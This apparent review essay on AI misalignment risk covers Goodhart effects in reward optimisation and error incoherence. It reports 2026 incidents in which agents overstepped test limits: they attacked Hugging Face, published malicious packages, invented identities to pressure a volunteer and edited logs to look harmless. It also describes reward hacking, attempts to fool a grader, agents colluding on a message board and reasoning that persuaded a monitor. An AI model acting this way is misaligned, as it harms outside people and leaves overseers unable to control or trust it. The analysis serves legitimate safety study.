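|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| Those scoring above 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| Those scoring above 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| Those scoring above 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Stricter selection helps at first, but beyond a certain point it mostly finds options that score well because of the bug. A bug of fixed size has this effect only over a limited range of scores. An error with a heavy-tailed distribution can have it at every scale, because extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, as they roughly do for wealth but not for adult height. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier, raising the selection threshold without limit brings the expected value of the goal back to the average of all the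 options. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit instead.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak regime, where proxy and goal are almost uncorrelated among the top options and further optimisation is useless, from a strong regime, where the correlation is negative and further optimisation does harm. For a goal that lies between 0 and 1, they show that exponentially distributed errors in the proxy produce the weak regime and heavy-tailed, power-law errors produce the strong one. By their rule of thumb for the power-law case, if the overall correlation is 0.9, choosing more narrowly than about the top half can already be counterproductive, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal itself has the heavier tail, however,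 the proxy remains an excellent guide.

The terms are not yet standard. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reserve "strong" for cases where optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, so the power-law case just described counts as weak. They call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy weakens among the top scores.

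When the error is independent of the goal, selecting every option that scores above a threshold does at least as well on average as choosing at random, because options with higher goal values are always at least as likely to pass. This guarantee no longer holds when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but extreme errors are more common where the goal value is lower. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value falls without limit. A video platform might face this problem if its most harmful videos were also the most likely to attract enormous numbers of clicks.

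El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose proxy was wrong only about how strongly past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for such a simple simulation, but the error in the proxy is easy to make.

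### Can developers find the turning point?

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. To see what happens when they push this too far, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate its judgements. This allowed them to look up the "true" score whenever they liked. As they optimised against a smaller model, the true score first rose and then fell. With one method, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest, the true score followed the curve

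true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. Independent normal errors would have slowed the rise but not reversed it, so these proxies had a worse kind of error.

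The turning point was predictable here because the true score was available. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI it never is. They begin with the gap between a trained model and the best possible model for its specified objective:

gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet, which is how an agent can learn to pay refunds when it should be solving problems. Optimisation error remains because the training algorithm stops before it finds the best weights. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice none is exactly zero, so even if the developers specify the objective perfectly, training almost surely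 does not deliver it.

In practice developers don't specify the objective perfectly, which adds another gap between it and the true goal. Maier and colleagues argue that because the true goal can't be written down mathematically, nobody can know how heavy-tailed the discrepancy is, or therefore predict where optimisation turns harmful. They consider the strong regime a "plausible default" and call for a principled limit on optimisation.

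Training never delivers an objective exactly, but this alone is weak evidence of danger, since no bridge matches its drawings exactly either. Optimisation error can even protect people, because a system that only partly maximises a bad proxy does less damage than one that maximises it fully.

The claim that an unknown tail is probably dangerous is harder to accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that although a correlation does not justify maximising a proxy, it does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful under stronger optimisation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores found only small gains. This is modest evidence against harm being the default, but it covers only two fairly small models, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably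 not independent of the goal and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

The claim about the turning point holds only in a weaker form. If developers paid people to carefully judge a sample of a model's work at intervals, and stopped training when the judgements got worse, they would find the turning point shortly after passing it. That is good enough when the problem is a chatbot whose answers have become too flattering, but not when it is a mistake that nobody can undo.

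### From a bad optimum to loss of control

Maier and colleagues also argue that continued optimisation is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. Goodhart's law alone does not support this conclusion, because it predicts bad results but does not explain why a system would resist correction. In a well-known example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Its score no longer reflected what its designers wanted, but they could still switch it off.

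For that they rely on instrumental convergence, and they acknowledge that their conclusion depends on it. This assumption is well supported only for agents with long-term goals, little concern for people and a real chance of near-absolute power. They add that developers cannot reliably train resistance away, because developers can neither specify exactly what counts as resistance nor guarantee that a model will learn the specification. But an imperfect penalty for resisting shutdown could still make resistance much rarer. Their argument gives a good reason to be cautious wherever harm would be irreversible, but it does not show that loss of control is the expected result.

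A catastrophe might not require resistance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do this, because it would struggle to get any software change accepted.

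Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. Under their conditions, an objective is safe for a highly capable agent only if it contains enough information about what people want:

bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. D measures how much better the safe objective must perform than an arbitrary one. They argue that the required amount of information is impossibly large, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

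The size depends heavily on the assumed values. If safety requires an average value of 0.5, and an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. No one could write that much by hand, but it is far less than the text developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues get their much larger figure by assuming that it could take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome.

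They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent. Human preferences are far more regular, so an agent that had learned how people feel about blackouts and famines could infer a good deal about floods. The theorem is therefore best read as a worst case, for an agent that cannot generalise from what it knows about people.

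### Does a model that understands people need a literal objective?

Language models do generalise about people, which is the basis of the best reply to these arguments. Older worries about AI often featured a machine that took its instructions literally, like the enchanted broom that floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* observes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. Developers might soon be able to use a model's judgements of whether outcomes are good as the objective, without writing down human values themselves.

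Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make a similar case for agents that store their goals as ordinary sentences and use a language model to plan. In one of their examples, engineers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent flipped the brick over instead. A person can tell a language agent to stack the bricks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents should lower estimates of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe by about a factor of ten.

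The reply largely answers the broom example. It also weakens any argument that developers are bound to fail because human values are too complicated to write down, since a language model has already learned a great deal about those values from its training text. In the example with three goods, a model asked to increase the first two would probably have learned that people also need the third.

Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its training. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and MIRI's researchers answer that making a system care was always the harder part. Developers now train agents with rewards for completing tasks, which reintroduces a proxy, however sensibly the instructions are worded. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention that models trained on human approval tend to tell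 users what they want to hear.

Using a model's judgement as the objective has a further difficulty, because that judgement is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues optimised against this kind of learned judge, and the true score eventually fell. Larger reward models helped in their experiment, so a better judge should help too. They also found that a larger chatbot exploited the judge's mistakes no more than a smaller one did, which is mildly encouraging. But the two chatbots had 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and neither could plan the way a superintelligence might.

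## How do present systems fail when they do something unintended?

By 2026 AI agents could plan and work for days, and several broke into the computers of real companies during cybersecurity tests that year. What we can learn about a superintelligence from such cases depends partly on whether the agent was steadily pursuing a wrong goal or failing erratically. An agent with a wrong goal will go wrong in the same direction every time, and its developers have to change the goal. Erratic failures differ from one attempt to the next, so operators can often catch them by running the agent several times and comparing the results.

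### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is steady and how much is erratic. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times, with different random choices each time, and split its average error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency. Error on multiple-choice questions can be split into bias and variance in several ways, and the three that were tested gave similar results.

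The simplest case is a single check that the model passes or fails. If it fails in a fraction p of its runs, the squared error is p, bias² is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p.

| Failures in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Operators can reduce variance by averaging several answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If variance makes up 90% of the error, averaging nine answers removes 80% of the error. If it makes up only 10%, averaging nine removes about 9%. Averaging is of little use to an agent that acts in the world, however, because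 an action such as deleting a file can't be averaged with other attempts.

### Longer reasoning makes mistakes less consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The tasks were to answer multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fix bugs in real software, and respond to questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. On all these tasks, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

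Difficulty could be part of the reason, since harder questions take longer. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, but this effect was much weaker, and it did not appear in Sonnet 4.

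Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

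Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This prediction goes well beyond the data. The models they tested all date from 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Bias is also defined only when there is a known right answer, so for open-ended safety questions they could measure only how much the answers varied.

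The most important limit of the study by Hägele and colleagues is that they believe none of their tasks had a badly specified reward, so their results are weak evidence about imperfect proxies. They worry that when developers do specify a reward badly, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. They call for more work on reward hacking.

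The measure also compares separate attempts, so it cannot detect consistency within a single attempt. A night watchman who steals on one shift in ten would have an incoherence of 90%, even if he follows a careful plan each time.

### How training comes to reward cheating

A system is reward hacking when it scores well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers intended. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face that all current frontier language models do this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capabilities.

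OpenAI's report shows how training can encourage this habit. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, which its interface did not allow. It gained more control of its machine than anyone had intended and used that control to change the time. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from training runs behind the model that led the attack, and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on.

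Developers cannot simply penalise every shortcut, because a hidden shortcut is often what a customer would want. They can penalise the ones they notice, and OpenAI reports that it has fixed the vast majority of those. But OpenAI trains models at such a scale that some tasks are broken or impossible without anyone knowing, and cheating may be the only way to earn a reward on those tasks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

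In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

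Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had inferred from a published paper about the test that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they tried to find a way to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers. They attacked another company largely because they were wrong about the grader.

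An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's own report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Both accounts attribute the behavior to wanting a passing score, but neither fully explains why some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. One agent noted that a step would help the message board but not itself, and took it anyway. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

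Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent trying to alert a human, and little sign that agents tried to deceive people, as opposed to the grader they imagined.

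These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators could not question the main model and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to read the records. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The agents assigned one another work, recorded results and kept several projects going for days. They also set off false alarms, accidentally impersonated each other and crashed their own machines. Much of this behaviour involved impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

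OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of them late that month. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test, but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found a serious breach of its own systems on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed testing two days later. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the messages. The message board was an unknown known for these leaders because their colleagues had knowledge that they lacked.

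### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Testers had told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. It then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

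Anthropic identified two faults. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign of coordination, concealment, or a goal beyond the exercise.

The evidence of bias comes from comparing the same model in two situations. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results from the incident without context, the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real only 1% of the time after an action. It mostly treated the internet as an elaborate simulation.

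Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated target instead.

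Reminders worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it has already received. This behavior is closer to rationalizing a mistake than to random error or the pursuit of a hidden goal.

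A second model, used only for research, broke off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original run is weak evidence of good judgement. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half the runs would have ended after about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, some runs might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

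Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company but, because the company had the same name as the fictional target, assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The model was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had been unable to abort its task.

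Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It also misjudged the models' motives at first. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

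### A rare failure that was persistent when it came

On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press a volunteer into approving the code, but the volunteer refused.

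AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not anticipated that they would use it against real people. AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

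In its first report, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which further examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

These runs show why the split between bias and variance can mislead. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If each run is scored as pass or fail, the incoherence is 79%, so most of the error looks erratic. But in the worst run, the agent researched its target, changed tactics when it met resistance, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Chance played a part in whether the misconduct began, but the misconduct was steady once it started.

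### From these agents to a superintelligence

The incidents partly support the idea that agents seek power as a means to other ends. Of the 100 agents in the Hugging Face sample, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for many purposes. But the agents wanted these resources in order to pass a test, and those that gave up their own runs for the others showed little attachment to survival. None of the investigations found the kind of long-term goal that the argument for catastrophe requires.

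They did find agents that gave too little weight to other people's interests when those interests conflicted with a task. This is one of the conditions for a catastrophe, and it appeared in models with a good deal of training in ethical behaviour. The agents did give those interests some weight, since some of them refused, vetoed or stopped.

More intelligence might not have helped. Mythos 5 could already tell a real system from a simulated one when it saw the evidence without context, and when questioned it sometimes acknowledged that its actions might do real harm, but it failed to act on what it could work out. A more intelligent model would probably make fewer mistakes like the imaginary grader, but it might also make more convincing excuses. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning about a simulation also persuaded one of the company's automated monitors.

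Training may help more. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has some evidence that additional alignment training explains part of the improvement. However, the two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. Whether such training carries over to very different situations is a separate question.

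The conditions were also unusual, because testers had removed safeguards and many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public product. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. So misconduct of this kind is probably very rare in ordinary use.

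How reassuring that is depends on the harm. If an agent did something catastrophic in one run out of a million, and the runs were independent, a million runs would give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Almost all of that error would count as variance, but averaging over runs would not prevent the catastrophe, because one bad run would be enough to cause it. In 2026 a volunteer could still refuse a suspicious piece of code, and Hugging Face could lock the remaining agents out. AISI describes the margin in several of its own cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance. A superintelligence would be much better at getting around that vigilance.

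## Which unknowns about superintelligence have been identified?

After AISI discovered what its agents were doing on the internet in 2026, other organisations could test for the same hazard. Researchers have named many more hazards, including some that would arise only with systems more capable than any today. Experiments could supply the missing knowledge about some of these hazards fairly soon, but decisive evidence about others might come only from a disaster they cause.

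### Five kinds of hazard

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the hazards of machine learning into five kinds: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, emergence, long tails, and adversaries and deception. The first two describe how much people know about a hazard, and the other three describe how it arises.

An emergent hazard appears only when a system grows or its parts combine, so nobody can find it by examining a smaller version or the separate parts. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although they had not specifically trained it for that. Long-tail hazards are rare, extreme events, such as a self-driving car meeting a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

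The category of adversaries and deception covers any person, system or force that attacks or misleads. Deception does not require a sophisticated mind. Hendrycks and colleagues mention simulated organisms, much simpler than a language model, that evolved to detect when someone was monitoring them, play dead during the check and behave differently afterwards.

These kinds of unknowns overlap. The stock market crash of 1987 was a long-tail event, and it was also a known unknown to the few people who saw it coming and an unknown unknown to almost everyone else. Something newly emerged starts as an unknown unknown and can become a known unknown once someone detects it.

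For detection to work, someone has to notice something odd, work out what it means and tell the people who can act. At OpenAI, staff noticed the agents' messages well before the attack on Hugging Face, but this did not prevent it.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose ten runs in a million are dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which about ten will be real. Staff who have checked hundreds of false alarms may stop looking carefully, a problem that Hendrycks and colleagues call alarm fatigue.

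### What safety benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by whether people are aware of the risk it tests for and whether they understand that risk.

| | People understand the risk | People do not yet understand it |
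|---|---|---|
| People are aware of the risk | Known knowns: 170 benchmarks | Known unknowns: 33 |
| People are not aware of it | Unknown knowns: 5 | Unknown unknowns: 2 |

A typical benchmark for known knowns tests a model on a fixed list of prompts that have tricked models before. Benchmarks for known unknowns often use software that repeatedly alters such prompts to find new ones that work. Yu and colleagues found that even these benchmarks largely omit what can go wrong when a model uses tools or reasons through many steps.

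The unknown knowns are problems that specialists have documented but safety testers rarely consider. One is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. The few benchmarks designed to find unknown unknowns have revealed some surprises, such as herd behavior in groups of models. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a clear statement of which risks they cover and leave out.

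The imbalance exists partly because benchmark designers have to decide in advance what counts as a failure, which is hard to do for a failure nobody has imagined. Open-ended exploration is better suited to finding unknown unknowns, and a count of benchmarks misses much of it. But tool use and long chains of action can be imagined in advance, and they were central to the break-ins of 2026.

### What goals does training instil?

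Developers know which outputs they rewarded but not what the model learned to pursue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, sabotage research to achieve a goal. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like AIs in science fiction.

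They also found that models trained on documents about Claude's character answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. The same gap appears in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public. A model's good values may therefore belong to a character it plays, and nobody knows exactly when the model will stop playing that character.

MIRI and Thorstad disagree about how much a system's good answers reveal about its values. A method that could read a model's goals directly from its network would largely settle the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing such a method by implanting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing whether it is found. A success would be encouraging, though a goal researchers planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that formed by accident.

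Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the network, now puts more effort into monitoring a model's internal activity and less into its older ambition of understanding networks completely. Researchers could develop a good method of reading a model's goals before superintelligence exists, since the work doesn't require one. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's current audits cannot rule out that even Opus 4.5 would choose a catastrophic action in some situation.

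### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot write a training example for every situation, so they depend on good behaviour carrying over from the examples they have. Kutasov and colleagues tested how well this works by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and then placing it in three kinds of fictional scenario, where it might be tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted the training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

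| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

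Training on advice was the most efficient, although it resembled the test the least. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed what to do. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose to 19%.

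Training a model on situations like those in a safety test can improve its score without fixing the wider problem, which makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to situations it did not cover. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages it, and they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models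 become more capable.

Lindsey was gloomier in December, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two assessments are compatible, because one training method can work well even if most do not. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that even the improved training has large gaps, since several of the models involved were newer than Opus 4.5, the first model trained that way.

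Another unknown is whether good behaviour learned in training will carry over to a system smarter than its trainers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist and now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Tom Reed in a podcast interview recorded in June 2026 that he had disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since they worked together at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would still behave well when developers scaled it up. Irving expects a "phase shift" once models surpass people. Until then, people can usually tell good work from bad and correct it, but after that he expects models to increasingly supply the feedback that trains their successors.

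Irving's distrust of generalisation comes partly from experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by present standards, and Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but he thinks companies are relying on this too heavily.

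Irving is not at the pessimistic end of the debate, however. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky guessed that present institutions could not align a superintelligence, and Irving held up his hand to signal strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

Observing how a system behaves once people can no longer check its work would settle the dispute, but nobody can do that until the system exists. Researchers can imitate the situation earlier by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. It would be a serious warning if the stronger model stopped behaving well, but continued good behaviour would be reassuring only to the extent that the experiment resembles people supervising a superintelligence.

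### Which capabilities would be enough for irreversible harm?

Irving (2026) argues in his TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, that an AI system could kill everyone with just four types of skill. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), these are hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving notes that companies already train for skills very close to these.

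Agents showed weaker forms of all four skills in 2026. They broke into companies, invented identities to pressure a volunteer, edited their records to look harmless and divided up work on a message board. But the volunteer refused, and hacking into one company is very different from controlling enough of the world's machinery to overpower humanity. The list doesn't specify how good a system would have to be at each skill. That depends partly on the defences, which are also improving.

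Irving considers the skills on his list sufficient for catastrophe, but they may not all be necessary, so a system that lacked one could still be dangerous. For example, a system that could not persuade anybody might rely on robots, and one that could not hide its thoughts might act too quickly for anyone to stop it. The absence of a skill would be reassuring only if every route to catastrophe required that skill, and nobody can be confident that a list of such skills is complete.

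Developers do not always know what their own models can do. After one early image generator was released, users discovered that its pictures became much better when they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to video game software, to their prompts. It is therefore easier to show through testing that a model has a skill than to show that it lacks one.

Researchers can safely test parts of the problem in advance, such as attacks on simulated networks or attempts to change volunteers' minds. But a fully realistic test of whether those parts together are enough to cause irreversible harm would risk causing it, so direct proof that they are enough would come only if the harm occurred.

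### How fast could AI research speed itself up?

If AI systems set off the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, its pace would determine how long people had to study each generation of AI before the next arrived. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models could choose informative experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best recruited human expert on each task, and models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

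If the doubling continued for another year, the ratio would be about 37. Research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments are only part of it. Suppose experiments take up a fraction f of research time and become e times as efficient, while everything else stays the same. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/e)

With f = 0.5, an e of 2.3 makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and even an e of 37 makes it less than twice as fast. The remaining work becomes the bottleneck unless AI can speed that up too. *TasteVal* therefore shows a large gain in one important skill, but not how fast the whole research process would be.

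The long-term pace also depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. For example, if the first doubling of research ability takes three months, each later doubling could take 20% less time than the one before, the same time, or 20% more.

| Time for each new doubling | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 7.3 months | 13 months |
| The same | 9 months | 2.5 years |
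| 20% more | 10.9 months | 6.5 years |

If the doubling times kept shrinking, any number of doublings would fit within 15 months, until some physical limit intervened. If they kept growing, people would have years to react. But the early data look fairly similar. After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than four months. Delays in releasing models or building data centres could easily hide that difference.

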